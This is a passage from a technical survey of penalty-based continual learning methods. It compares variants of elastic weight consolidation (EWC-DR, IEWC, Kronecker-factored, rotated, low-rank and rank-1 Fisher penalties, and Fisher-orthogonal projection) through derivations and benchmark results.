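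EWC-DR was still much more accurate than EWC and MAS on ImageNet-Subset, which has 100 classes of photographs. The network learned 50 classes first, then ten more in each of five later tasks. It stored no old images and had to choose among all the classes it had seen. Final accuracy was 11.44% with EWC, 21.06% with MAS and 66.18% with EWC-DR. A network that knew only the first 50 classes could score at most 50%, so EWC-DR must have allowed a good deal of new learning too.

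Liu and Chang also trained a pretrained vision-and-language network on four tasks in sequence, starting with questions about photographs. After the last task, average accuracy across all four was 43.0% with EWC and 52.6% with EWC-DR. On the second task, which asks whether a statement about a pair of photographs is true, accuracy fell from 72.9% to 52.1% with EWC, barely better than guessing, and from 72.8% to 66.5% with EWC-DR.

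### The baseline behind the large gain

Liu and Chang's EWC baseline almost certainly used the minibatch shortcut, which squares the gradient of a whole batch instead of each example's gradient. They used batches of 128 and built their experiments on the PyCIL library, whose EWC code takes this shortcut, according to van de Ven. Their pseudocode for EWC-DR also takes it, averaging the reversed loss over a batch, then computing one gradient and squaring it.

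The shortcut doesn't affect the two methods equally. If $g$ is one example's gradient for some weight and $\bar g$ is the average over a random batch of $b$ examples, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar g^{\,2}] = (\mathbb{E}[g])^2 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(g)}{b}$$

For EWC, the first term is close to zero at the end of training, so its importance estimates are about 128 times too small. EWC-DR uses the reversed loss, which training never minimised, so its gradients generally don't average to zero and the first term doesn't shrink with the batch size. With the same $\lambda$, EWC-DR would therefore apply a much stronger penalty than EWC even if no gradient had vanished.

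This matters because the only tuning Liu and Chang show is for EWC-DR. On CIFAR-100 they varied its $\lambda$ from 1,000 to 50,000 and found the best accuracy at about 10,000 to 20,000. For the vision-and-language tasks they kept the settings of the benchmark's original paper. Both methods learned the last of those tasks about equally well, with 59.3% for EWC and 59.4% for EWC-DR. Since EWC-DR forgot less without learning less, EWC's penalty was probably too weak, and a larger $\lambda$ might have closed part of the gap.

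### Choosing what to preserve

Wiest first chooses a quantity that depends on the weights and that training on a new task should leave unchanged, such as the loss on each old example. Training should then minimise the new loss while keeping this quantity at its old value. Nobody can check this constraint once the old data are gone, so Wiest replaces it with a penalty on the squared change in the quantity, and estimates that change from the quantity's slope at the anchor.

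Suppose the quantity is the loss on old example $n$, and $g_n$ is its gradient. Moving the weights by $\delta$ changes this loss by about $g_n^\top\delta$. The average of the squared changes is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n (g_n^\top\delta)^2 = \delta^\top\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_n g_n g_n^\top\Big)\delta$$

The matrix in brackets is the empirical Fisher. EWC with true labels thus follows from trying to keep each old example's loss constant, without using curvature. This justification doesn't depend on how well the empirical Fisher approximates the Hessian, which was Kunstner and colleagues' main complaint. The derivation also shows why well-learned examples are poorly protected. Near the anchor, the loss on such an example hardly changes, so the example adds little to the penalty, although later training can still move the weights far enough to ruin performance on it.

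Wiest's alternative is to preserve the network's output, except for changes that leave the loss the same. For each example, the sets of logits that give the same loss form a surface, and the new penalty is the squared distance between the logits and that surface. The change in loss is roughly this distance times the steepness of the loss, so dividing by the steepness recovers the distance. The importance of weight $i$ becomes

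$$\Omega_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \frac{g_{n,i}^2}{\lVert r_n\rVert^2 + \tau}$$

where $r_n$ is the list of gaps $p_k - y_k$ for example $n$, and $\tau$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Wiest calls the method improved EWC (IEWC). Wu and colleagues had proposed the same division in 2024 for natural gradient descent. It works with any differentiable loss, whereas reversing the logits makes sense only for classification. But it needs every example's gradient separately, which rules out the minibatch shortcut.

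The table shows how much one example contributes in the two-class case, depending on the probability the network assigns to the example's true label. The IEWC values omit $\tau$.

| Importance estimate | 99% | 60% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, true labels | 0.0001 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| EWC, exact Fisher | 0.0099 | 0.24 | 0.0099 |
| EWC-DR | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.0001 |
| IEWC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The constant $\tau$ brings back some of the original problem. Wiest set it to 1% of the median value of $\lVert r_n\rVert^2$ in each task. An example whose gap is a tenth of the median gets about half the normal weight, and one whose gap is a hundredth of the median gets about 1% of it. An example that the network fits perfectly still gets no protection.

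### Mislabelled examples and the held-out test

A mislabelled example usually has a large gap, because the network has learned from the other examples to predict something else. EWC with true labels should therefore give mislabelled examples far too much influence. Wiest checked this with a small network that sorted 512 random points into two classes, after flipping 5% of the labels. The flipped points supplied 78% of the total importance under EWC and 5% after normalisation, averaged over 20 runs. When Wiest flipped 20% of the labels, the shares were 74% and 20%.

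This effect also reduced accuracy in a larger test. On CIFAR-100 with correct labels, EWC scored 56.2% and IEWC 59.8%. With a quarter of the training labels flipped, EWC dropped to 27.7% and IEWC to 53.2%. Neither experiment included EWC with labels sampled from the network. The table above suggests that this version would also give little weight to a mislabelled example if the network confidently predicts a different label, so dividing by the gradient scale may not be the only fix.

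The best evidence for IEWC comes from the held-out test that Wiest also used to compare sampled labels with true ones. Wiest chose $\lambda$ on separate validation data. The images came from ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renderings. Training left most of the pretrained network's weights frozen and changed only low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small matrix products added to frozen weight matrices. Over ten orderings of the classes, average accuracy was 64.16% with EWC and 66.16% with IEWC, a gain of 2.00 points (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07).

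This improvement is real but small compared with EWC's 36-point gain over training without protection. IEWC, like EWC, did best at the largest $\lambda$ that Wiest tried. In a single validation run, raising $\tau$ to the full median improved IEWC's accuracy by 2.6 points. The larger constant reduces the weight of well-learned examples again, so giving all examples nearly equal weight may not be ideal.

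On the language benchmark TRACE, IEWC scored 0.11 points lower than EWC, with a confidence interval from −1.48 to 1.27. This is little evidence for or against IEWC, since EWC itself did no better than unprotected training on TRACE.

### Conflicting results for EWC-DR

Wiest included EWC-DR in a broader set of experiments, but not in the held-out test. The table gives final accuracy for ImageNet-R and CIFAR-100, the benchmark's own score for TRACE, and the average overlap between predicted and true regions for VOC, where the network outlines objects in photographs. All values are percentages.

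| Benchmark | EWC | EWC-DR | IEWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 59.8 | 56.9 | 63.3 |
| CIFAR-100, correct labels | 56.2 | 59.3 | 59.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 25% of labels flipped | 27.7 | 46.0 | 53.2 |
| TRACE | 59.7 | 59.7 | 59.4 |
| VOC segmentation | 9.5 | 30.8 | 46.8 |

On ImageNet-R, EWC-DR scores 2.9 points below EWC, the method it is meant to repair, which is hard to reconcile with Liu and Chang's gain of more than 50 points on ImageNet-Subset. The deficit is weak evidence, because EWC's accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 3.4 points and Wiest chose the settings using the same scores that the table reports. Choosing settings this way probably favours IEWC most, because it has $\tau$ to tune as well as $\lambda$.

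Tuning probably explains part of why the huge advantage disappeared. Wiest searched for a separate $\lambda$ for each method and got 333 for EWC and 3 for EWC-DR on ImageNet-R. With a penalty strength 111 times that of EWC-DR, EWC no longer lagged behind. The networks also differ. Liu and Chang trained theirs from scratch on ImageNet-Subset, while Wiest's was pretrained and changed only through adapters. Plain EWC may need less repair in that setting. Zheng, in *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*, likewise finds that importance penalties remain effective with low-rank adapters.

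Tuning can't be the whole explanation. Wiest also searched for EWC's best $\lambda$ in the segmentation experiment, and EWC still scored about the same as unprotected training, which reached 9.2%. EWC-DR scored more than three times that. So reversing the logits can help even against a tuned baseline, but Liu and Chang's results on ImageNet-Subset probably overstate how much.

### Classes that never meet in training

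EWC can also fail a class-incremental test for a reason largely unrelated to the importance estimates. Van de Ven and Tolias trained the same kind of network on split MNIST and tested it in three ways. Their domain-incremental test lies between the other two. The network isn't given the pair a digit belongs to, but it only has to classify the digit as the first or second of its pair. Replay here means training on artificial images of earlier digits, labeled with the old network's predictions.

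| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 87.2% | 59.2% | 19.9% |
| EWC | 98.6% | 64.0% | 20.0% |
| Replay | 99.6% | 96.8% | 91.8% |
| All tasks together | 99.7% | 98.4% | 97.9% |

A network that recognises only the last two of the ten digits scores about 20%, so EWC did no better than no protection in the class-incremental test. A badly chosen $\lambda$ is an unlikely cause, because van de Ven and Tolias searched an unusually wide range of values. The importance estimates were of some use, since a network trained with EWC could still distinguish the two digits in each pair when given the pair. On ten permuted-digit tasks, where the class-incremental test requires naming both the digit and the permutation, EWC scored 25.0%, compared with 17.3% for no protection and 96.4% for replay.

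*Three types of incremental learning* offers a hypothesis for this. Learning to tell zeros from ones, and later twos from threes, never requires the network to tell a one from a two. A penalty can perfectly preserve the network's ability to tell zeros from ones without teaching it to tell ones from twos. When the network trains on new classes alone, it can also easily lower its loss by raising those classes' logits for every input. The weights that feed those logits mattered little to the old tasks, so the penalty barely restricts changes to them, and the network starts to label old images as new classes. Some EWC programs compute the new task's loss over the new classes only, so the old and new logits are never compared during training.

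A classifier can compare old and new classes when it classifies an image instead of during training. *Three types of incremental learning* also tested a classifier that trains a separate generative model for each class and picks the class whose model fits the image best. It reached 93.8% on split MNIST and 46.8% on split CIFAR-100, where training on all the classes together gave 49.8%. EWC scored 8.2% on split CIFAR-100, although it had reached 76.3% in the task-incremental version.

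Liu and Chang's results on ImageNet-Subset partly fit this hypothesis. They divided the 100 classes into tasks in six ways. For each division, the table compares final accuracy with the share of classes in the last task and the share of all pairs of classes that appear together in some task.

| Division of the 100 classes | Classes in last task | Pairs trained together | EWC | EWC-DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
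| 50, then 5 tasks of 10 | 10% | 29% | 11.4% | 66.2% |
| 50, then 10 tasks of 5 | 5% | 27% | 5.8% | 58.9% |
| 5 tasks of 20 | 20% | 19% | 20.8% | 54.8% |
| 40, then 20 tasks of 3 | 3% | 17% | 3.7% | 43.4% |
| 10 tasks of 10 | 10% | 9% | 10.6% | 35.0% |
| 20 tasks of 5 | 5% | 4% | 5.3% | 17.2% |

EWC's accuracy is always within 1.5 points of the share of classes in the last task, just as on split MNIST. EWC-DR does much better without storing or generating any old images, so a penalty alone can achieve more in a class-incremental test than van de Ven and Tolias's results suggested. But its accuracy falls steadily as fewer pairs of classes train together, as expected if the missing comparisons were the remaining problem. The divisions with fewer such pairs mostly also have more tasks, and each extra task is another chance to forget, so the table can't separate the two causes.

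EWC-DR may also owe some of its success to a large first task. A network that has learned 50 classes already has features that are useful for recognising others, and a strong penalty can protect old classes by keeping those features almost fixed. Liu and Chang compared EWC-DR with FeTrIL, which freezes the network's features after the first task. On CIFAR-100, with a first task of 50 classes and five more of ten, accuracy averaged over the sequence was 66.3% for FeTrIL and 63.9% for EWC-DR. Liu and Chang didn't report results for a penalty that treats all weights equally, so it's unclear how much of EWC-DR's gain comes from estimating which weights matter rather than from holding the whole network still.

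## Penalties that account for weights acting together

EWC's diagonal penalty treats each weight as if its effect on the old task didn't depend on the others. Several later methods include some of these interactions. In most tests they reduced forgetting more than diagonal EWC or restricted new learning less, and a few need little extra storage. But better curvature estimates don't reliably fix poor performance on class-incremental tests, and the diagonal penalty is often good enough in a network with many spare weights.

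### What the diagonal gets wrong

Take again an old task that depends only on the sum of two weights, this time with a best sum of 2:

$$L_{\text{old}} = \tfrac{1}{2}k\,(\theta_1+\theta_2-2)^2$$

Training might end at $\theta_1 = \theta_2 = 1$, where all four entries of the Hessian are $k$. Moving the weights by (1, −1) then leaves the old loss unchanged, while moving them by (1, 1) raises it by $2k$. The diagonal penalty with $\lambda = 1$ is $k$ in both cases. Doubling $\lambda$ makes the penalty correct for the harmful change (1, 1), but also raises it to $2k$ for the harmless change (1, −1).

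The error grows with the number of weights. If the old task depends on the sum of $n$ weights, raising them all by 1 raises the old loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}kn^2$, while the diagonal penalty is only $\tfrac{1}{2}kn$. For 400 weights feeding one unit, the penalty is 400 times too small. A $\lambda$ of 400 would fix that, but it would also make the penalty 400 times larger in the 399 independent directions that leave the sum unchanged. Neighbouring pixels in real inputs often brighten and darken together, which has a similar effect even though the correlation isn't perfect.

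### The size of the full matrix

The full Hessian gives the right penalty for both changes, but it is hard to store even for a small network. A digit-recognition network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 400 units and ten outputs has 314,000, 160,400 and 4,010 weights and biases in its three layers, or 478,410 in total. Its Hessian has the square of that number of entries, about $2.3 \times 10^{11}$, and takes up 0.9 terabytes at four bytes per entry. Symmetry halves the storage needed, but the diagonal alone takes only 1.9 megabytes.

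The program would also have to multiply the matrix by the vector of weight changes at every training step, which takes over 1,000 times as many multiplications as an ordinary step on 128 images. For a language model with three billion weights, storing the matrix would take 36 million terabytes.

### Kronecker factors

Within a single layer, the Hessian has a structure that makes it far smaller to store. Let $a$ be the layer's inputs and $h = Wa$ the sums that its units compute from them. The slope of the loss along weight $W_{ij}$ is $a_j$ times the slope along $h_i$. Differentiating again gives

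$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial W_{ij}\,\partial W_{kl}} = a_j a_l \cdot \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h_i\,\partial h_k}$$

For a single training example, every entry of the layer's Hessian is the product of an entry from a small matrix about the inputs and an entry from a small matrix about the outputs. The matrix of all such products is the Kronecker product of the two small matrices.

A layer with 400 inputs and 400 units has 160,000 weights, so its Hessian has $2.56 \times 10^{10}$ entries. The two small matrices have 160,000 entries each, or 320,000 together. Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, used this structure to build a penalty, which works as follows:

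1. After the old task, run old examples through the network and average the products $a_j a_l$ for each layer.
2. Average the corresponding matrix for the layer's outputs, using the Fisher information so that the penalty can't become negative.
3. Store these two averages and the anchor.
4. During new training, multiply the layer's matrix of weight changes by one average on each side. The result, times $\lambda$, is the gradient of the penalty.

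For the 400-by-400 layer, step 4 takes about 128 million multiplications, roughly as many as training that layer on a batch of 250 images. This makes training noticeably slower but still feasible.

In the two-weight example, if both inputs are always 1, the input matrix is a two-by-two block of ones, the output matrix is the single number $k$, and their product is the exact Hessian.

Multiplying the average squared input by the average output curvature can give the wrong importance when the data vary, because the average of a product is not generally the product of the averages. For example, if half the examples have a squared input of 2 and zero output curvature, and the other half have zero input and an output curvature of 2, the product is zero for every example. The weight never matters, but multiplying the averages gives it an importance of 1.

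The method also leaves out all interactions between layers. For example, suppose a network has one weight in each of two layers, its output is $\theta_1\theta_2$, and its old loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}k(\theta_1\theta_2-1)^2$. If both weights start at 1, raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 changes the output only from 1 to 0.99, so the loss rises by $0.00005k$. A layer-by-layer penalty for the same change is $0.01k$, 200 times the actual increase.

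Ritter and colleagues first tested the penalty on 50 permuted-digit tasks, using a network with two hidden layers of only 100 units each. The Kronecker-factored version kept average accuracy across all the tasks above 90%, almost matching a network trained on all of them together, while the diagonal version did clearly worse.

In their formulation the theoretically correct penalty strength is 1, but the Kronecker version worked best at 3. At that value the network was about equally accurate on the first and latest tasks. They found no value that balanced the two tasks this way for the diagonal version, as expected from the two-weight example.

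Recomputing the curvature of every old task at the current weights, which requires the old data, hardly changed accuracy. This is reassuring for methods like online EWC, which add up importance estimates computed at earlier values of the weights.

A second experiment trained one ten-way classifier on the digits 0 to 4 and then on 5 to 9. The Kronecker-factored penalty did only slightly better than the diagonal one. After a search over penalty strengths up to a million, both did much better than the roughly 50% accuracy that earlier work had reported for EWC.

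The third experiment used five image datasets in sequence, with a separate output layer for each. The table shows accuracy after training on the last dataset. Both penalties keep a single anchor, as Huszár recommended.

| Dataset, in training order | Diagonal | Kronecker factors |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 96.5% | 97.2% |
| notMNIST (letters) | 93.4% | 94.8% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 88.1% | 90.4% |
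| SVHN (street numbers) | 81.8% | 85.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 53.8% | 59.1% |
| Average | 82.7% | 85.4% |

The advantage grows from 0.7 points on the first dataset to 5.3 on the last, so most of the gain seems to come from learning new tasks better rather than remembering old ones. A diagonal penalty strong enough to protect the early datasets also blocks many harmless changes. Synaptic intelligence protected the early datasets too weakly, scoring 57.6% on CIFAR-10 but only 87.3% on MNIST.

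### Rotating the weights

A change of coordinates solves the problem in the two-weight example. With $u = (\theta_1+\theta_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $v = (\theta_1-\theta_2)/\sqrt{2}$, the old loss has a curvature of $2k$ along $u$, none along $v$, and no interaction between them, so a diagonal penalty on $u$ and $v$ is exact.

Liu, Masana and colleagues (2018), in *Rotate your Networks*, did this for whole layers. Finding the ideal rotation for all the weights in a layer would require the full Fisher matrix, so they looked for one rotation of the layer's inputs and another of its outputs. They computed the same two small matrices that Kronecker factoring uses, and took the rotations $U_1$ and $U_2$ that make each one diagonal. The layer's weights become

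$$W' = U_2^\top W\,U_1$$

Two fixed layers, one on each side of $W'$, apply the rotations to the signals, so the network's output stays the same. Ordinary EWC then runs on $W'$. If the inputs and output gradients were independent, as Kronecker factoring assumes, the rotated Fisher would be exactly diagonal and the two methods would give the same penalty.

Liu and colleagues measured how accurate this approximation is in a ten-input, ten-unit layer of a tiny network. The diagonal held 40.8% of the matrix's energy (usually the sum of squared entries) before rotation and 74.4% after. The approximation omits the remaining quarter, along with all interactions between layers.

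The experiments split each dataset's classes into two tasks and required the network to choose among all of them.

| Dataset | EWC | Rotated EWC |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 89.3% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 37.5% | 42.5% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 45.3% | 48.4% |
| Stanford-40 (human actions) | 50.4% | 52.5% |

The gains are consistent, but the individual figures are noisy. On MNIST, raising EWC's penalty strength from 100 to 1,000 lowered accuracy on the first task, averaged over only three runs, from 85.8% to 78.4%, although a stronger penalty should protect that task better. Rotating only the convolutional layers brought no gain over EWC when each method used its best penalty strength, so the benefit came mainly from the fully connected layers.

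When the Stanford classes were split into four tasks, the gap was wider, with a final accuracy of 23.0% for EWC and 37.2% for the rotated version. Even so, accuracy on the first task fell from 81.5% to 12.0% with rotation, and to zero without it. One likely reason is that both versions computed the Fisher information only from the most recent task, which left earlier tasks without direct protection.

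### How much of the Fisher lies off the diagonal

de Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning through Control Minimization*, computed the full Fisher for a network large enough to learn digits properly. It had two hidden layers of 64 units, which makes about 55,000 weights and three billion matrix entries. They measured how well a simpler matrix $M$ matches the full Fisher $F$ by

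$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_{ij} M_{ij}F_{ij}}{\lVert M\rVert\,\lVert F\rVert}$$

where $\lVert M\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The overlap is 1 if the two matrices are the same up to a scale factor, which $\lambda$ could absorb. It was about 0.09 for the diagonal and 0.01 for a matrix that gives every weight equal importance.

Squaring the diagonal's overlap gives its share of the sum of squares, which is only 0.8%. The share in the ten-by-ten layer is much higher, at 40.8%, probably because the diagonal makes up a larger fraction of a smaller matrix. It holds 1% of the entries in a matrix for 100 weights but 0.002% in one for 55,000.

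If $r$ directions had the same curvature and all the others had none, the overlap for equal importance would be $\sqrt{r/N}$ in a network with $N$ weights. With 55,000 weights, the overlap of 0.01 corresponds to $r \approx 5$, though rounding allows anything from one to a dozen. So a few directions seem to dominate the old task's curvature, and each involves many weights at once.

The diagonal can still reduce forgetting when the overlap is low. De Haan and colleagues started every method from the same trained weights and adjusted the training so that each reached 90% on the new task after the same number of steps. Diagonal EWC still forgot less than unprotected training. The new task pushes the weights more in some directions than in others, and the overlap doesn't account for which directions those are.

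Even a penalty with the full Fisher failed when the network had to choose among old and new classes. The combined loss fell at first, levelled off and then rose. De Haan and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable because each new example lowers the old classes' outputs in its own way. The penalty's gradient depends only on the current weights, not on the example, so it can't cancel these changes.

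This explains why the failure is common, but it doesn't hold in every case. The rotated penalty reached 93.1% on two-task MNIST in the same kind of test, and Liu and Chang's reversed-logit version of EWC reached 66% on ImageNet-Subset.

Equilibrium Fisher Control stores only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. For each unit, it multiplies the penalty's gradient on the incoming weights by the unit's current inputs, which gives a signal that resists changes to the unit's activity. A second signal pushes the network towards the correct answer. The program runs the network repeatedly until its activity settles, and only then updates the weights. Both signals spread through the whole network, so protecting one weight affects updates to others, including those in other layers.

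On two-task split MNIST, the old task's loss rose about as much as with the full Fisher. The table gives class-incremental accuracy on longer sequences, where the replay method stored 200 old examples.

| Benchmark | EWC | Equilibrium Fisher Control | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 19.8% | 51.4% | 71.1% |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 20.9% | 50.2% | 62.3% |
| Split Tiny-ImageNet | 4.6% | 8.8% | 10.5% |

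When the network was given the task identity, the differences were small. On split MNIST, EWC reached 97.2% and Equilibrium Fisher Control 98.3%, but plain gradient descent already reached 98.1%, so there was hardly any forgetting to prevent. Equilibrium Fisher Control is also slow, because the network's activity has to settle at every training step. de Haan and colleagues describe it as a proof of principle that doesn't scale well to larger networks.

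### Low-rank summaries

If a few directions dominate the curvature, a program can store those directions instead of the matrix. A rank-$r$ penalty has the form

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{r} h_j\,(v_j^\top\delta)^2$$

where each $v_j$ is a direction in the space of all the weights and $h_j$ is the curvature along it. The two-weight example needs only one direction, (1, 1), with $h = k$. For the network with 478,410 weights, ten directions take up 19 megabytes. Each direction covers the whole network, so this kind of penalty can include interactions between layers, which Kronecker factors and layer-by-layer rotations can't.

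Yin, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization and Generalization of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, treat EWC, Kronecker factoring and similar methods as different approximations of the old loss's Hessian. One version of their method stores a low-rank approximation of this Hessian. Benzing notes that they could use the full Hessian on small networks. Their experiments on three standard benchmarks suggest that a more accurate Hessian reduces forgetting. *Generalized Variational Continual Learning* derives the same low-rank approximation by fitting a very narrow Gaussian to the weights.

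A purely low-rank penalty does not penalize movement outside its $r$ directions. This resembles the false zeros in the 2017 noise test, where EWC did not protect weights that the agent turned out to need. Adding low-rank corrections to EWC's diagonal avoids this.

*Continual Learning With Quasi-Newton Methods* (2025) combines EWC with a quasi-Newton estimate of the Hessian. The method samples small displacements of the weights and records how the gradient changes for each. The change in the gradient is approximately the Hessian times the displacement, so each pair of displacement and gradient change shows how the curvature acts in one direction. One version of the method stores $M+1$ vectors for $M$ pairs. The estimated curvature can be negative in some directions, which would make the penalty decrease as the weights moved away from their old values, so the method corrects the estimate to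 keep the penalty positive.

### One direction in diffusion models

In diffusion models, a single direction may be nearly enough to describe the empirical Fisher. These models generate images by learning to remove noise, and their training images range from slightly noisy to almost pure noise. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025) argue in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* that when noise dominates, the best prediction for every image is roughly a scaled copy of the input. If the network then behaves like a linear function, the gradient for each example is a multiple of the average gradient $\mu$, and the empirical Fisher is approximately $c\,\mu\mu^\top$ for some number $c$.

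They checked this on a diffusion model of handwritten digits, which was small enough for its full Fisher matrix to fit in memory. They computed gradients for 1,024 examples at each of nine noise levels. The second-largest curvature was 2.2% of the largest at the noise level where one direction was most dominant, and still below 40% at the lowest noise level.

The diagonal had a relative error close to 1.0 at every level, hardly better than a matrix of zeros. This agrees with the measurement on the digit classifier, where an overlap of 0.09 corresponds to a relative error of 0.996.

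The resulting penalty is $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}c\,(\mu^\top\delta)^2$. It requires storing one vector and one anchor per old task, the same storage as diagonal EWC with separate penalties.

Wang and colleagues combined it with distillation, a form of replay in which the old network generates images and the new one learns to treat them as the old one did. Their longest test divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 20 tasks, using 32-by-32-pixel images. They measured image quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when generated images are more like real ones. They measured forgetting as the rise in a task's FID from the end of its own training to the end of the sequence, averaged across tasks.

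| Method | Final average FID | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 69.0 (± 2.2) | 46.2 (± 12.9) |
| Distillation and diagonal EWC | 73.8 (± 2.8) | 25.8 (± 9.4) |
| Distillation and rank-1 EWC | 48.5 (± 1.9) | 15.2 (± 4.8) |
| Diagonal EWC only | 86.1 (± 4.2) | 34.2 (± 3.6) |
| Rank-1 EWC only | 74.3 (± 1.9) | 41.3 (± 1.8) |

With distillation, the rank-1 penalty produced clearly better images than the diagonal penalty, but the difference in forgetting was only about one standard error, from three runs. Without distillation, forgetting was at least as high with the rank-1 penalty as with the diagonal one on all four datasets. That makes sense because the rank-1 penalty constrains only one direction, and distillation, when used, presumably constrains the others.

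The penalty strength $\lambda$ may have been poorly chosen for the diagonal matrix. Wang and colleagues give a single value, 15,000, though the two matrices can differ greatly in scale. On CIFAR-10, adding the diagonal penalty to distillation made both image quality and forgetting worse, and a weaker penalty might have avoided that.

At an exact minimum the average gradient is zero, so $\mu$ would have no direction. The penalty therefore relies on training having stopped slightly short of the minimum and on the remaining gradient pointing in the right direction.

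### Projection instead of a penalty

A program can also remove the harmful part of each update instead of penalising it. Orthogonal gradient descent, an earlier method, stores gradients of the network's outputs on old examples and makes every new update perpendicular to all of them. In the two-weight example the stored gradient is (1, 1), so the projection removes any change to the sum of the weights and leaves the change (1, −1) intact.

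*Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* defines "perpendicular" using the Fisher information, which measures how much a change in the weights affects the network's predictions. Ordinary right angles depend on how the programmer scales the weights. The method keeps 80 gradients per task. Each is the gradient of the correct class's logit, which, unlike the gradient of the loss, doesn't vanish when the network is confident.

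Let $G$ hold the stored gradients as columns, let $g$ be the new task's gradient, and let $F_{\text{old}}$ and $F_{\text{new}}$ be the Fisher matrices of the old and new tasks. The method moves the weights against $F_{\text{new}}^{-1}Pg$, rescaled to a fixed length, where

$$P = I - BM^{-1}B^\top, \qquad B = F_{\text{old}}G, \qquad M = B^\top F_{\text{new}}^{-1}B$$

Despite the method's name, this formula does not produce exactly Fisher-orthogonal updates. For a single weight with $F_{\text{old}} = 1$, $F_{\text{new}} = 2$, and stored and current gradients of 1, the update should be zero because the only direction is protected. Instead, $P = 1 - 2 = -1$, and the weight moves in the direction that raises the new loss. Multiplying the final $B^\top$ by $F_{\text{new}}^{-1}$ on its right would make the update zero. The error comes from an earlier step in the derivation, which compares the raw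 gradient with a rescaled one. Unless the code differs from the paper, the experiments did not test exact Fisher-orthogonality.

In practice the method uses only the diagonal of both Fisher matrices, so all its information about interactions between weights comes from the stored gradients. It did better than EWC on split MNIST and split CIFAR-10, about as well on digits at five rotations, and worse on split CIFAR-100. It did poorly on permuted MNIST, possibly because successive tasks have so little in common. The EWC baseline had the narrow range of penalty strengths described earlier, which makes the method's better results hard to judge.

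Training took 40% to 80% longer than with EWC. The method also needs considerable storage, since 80 gradients for the 90,000-weight digit network come to about 7 million numbers per task. The penalty doesn't protect any interaction that doesn't show up in those 80 gradients.

### The case for the diagonal

People usually defend the diagonal because it scales linearly with the number of weights and because it works. The scaling argument is decisive against the full matrix but weaker against the alternatives. For the network with 478,410 weights, the Kronecker factors of all three layers contain about 1.26 million numbers, 2.6 times as many as the diagonal, and a rank-1 penalty needs no more numbers than the diagonal.

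Kronecker factors become too large in very wide layers. For its last layer, a language model that chooses among 100,000 tokens would need an output factor with $10^{10}$ entries, which would take up 40 gigabytes.

Diagonal penalties are easier to store over many tasks because the sum of two diagonal matrices is also diagonal. Online EWC therefore needs the same storage after 50 tasks as after one. The sum of two Kronecker products generally isn't a Kronecker product, so an exact total needs a new pair of factors for every layer and task, which comes to 63 million numbers after 50 tasks. Merging the factors is a further approximation. Rotations have the same difficulty because each task has its own rotation, and low-rank penalties accumulate new directions as tasks are added.

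How much a penalty gains in practice from accounting for weights acting together depends largely on how crowded the network is. In Benzing's test on ten permuted-digit tasks, the diagonal methods all reached about 97%, leaving little room for a better curvature estimate to improve the result. That network had two hidden layers of 2,000 units, or about 5.6 million weights. Ritter and colleagues found a large advantage for Kronecker factors in a network with about 90,000 weights trained on 50 tasks. Blocking harmless routes to a solution for the new task matters more in a crowded network, because a network with spare weights can still find a solution when many of those routes are blocked.

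*Bayesian Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), a study of pretrained models, also favours Kronecker factors as the more accurate description of the loss.

### What a fixed-size summary can preserve

All these methods replace the old data with a summary of limited size. In linear regression with squared error, the loss is exactly quadratic, so the anchor and the full Hessian reproduce it everywhere, up to a constant. A model with $d$ weights needs $d$ numbers for the anchor and $d(d+1)/2$ for the Hessian, regardless of how many examples the old task had.

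Even here, a smaller summary loses information. If the penalty leaves out a direction with curvature $h$, training on the new task can move the weights a distance $m$ along it without penalty, and the old loss rises by $\tfrac{1}{2}hm^2$. This increase is small if the curvature falls off quickly after the first few directions.

In *Memory-Statistics Tradeoff in Continual Learning with Structural Regularization*, Li, Wu and Braverman (2025) analysed this trade-off for two regression tasks learned in sequence. They measured memory by the number of vectors that define the penalty. Using more vectors lowered the combined error on the two tasks, and a suitable penalty performed nearly as well as training on both tasks at once.

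In a deep network the loss isn't quadratic, so even the full Hessian is only a local description. Yin and colleagues worked out when a training step that lowers the approximate loss also lowers the true one. Let $d_k$ be the distance from the current weights to the anchor of old task $k$. Let $\epsilon$ bound the error of the stored matrices in any direction, and let $\rho$ bound how fast the true Hessian changes as the weights move. With $K$ tasks including the new one, and a small enough step size, the step is safe if the gradient of the approximate loss is larger than

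$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\left(\epsilon\,d_k + \rho\,d_k^2\right)$$

A better matrix reduces only the first term of the bound. Once the weights have moved further than $\epsilon/\rho$, the second term is larger, and even a perfect Hessian would remove less than half of the bound. If $\epsilon$ is 2 and $\rho$ is 10, this happens beyond a distance of 0.2. The condition is sufficient but not always necessary, so training can go well even when the condition isn't met. But Yin and colleagues constructed two-task cases that violate the condition and where the true and approximate gradients point in opposite directions.

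Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020) proved in *Optimal Continual Learning Has Perfect Memory and Is NP-hard* that avoiding forgetting altogether generally requires perfect memory of the earlier tasks. A learner that never forgets must always find a weight setting that performs acceptably on every task so far. They proved that this problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

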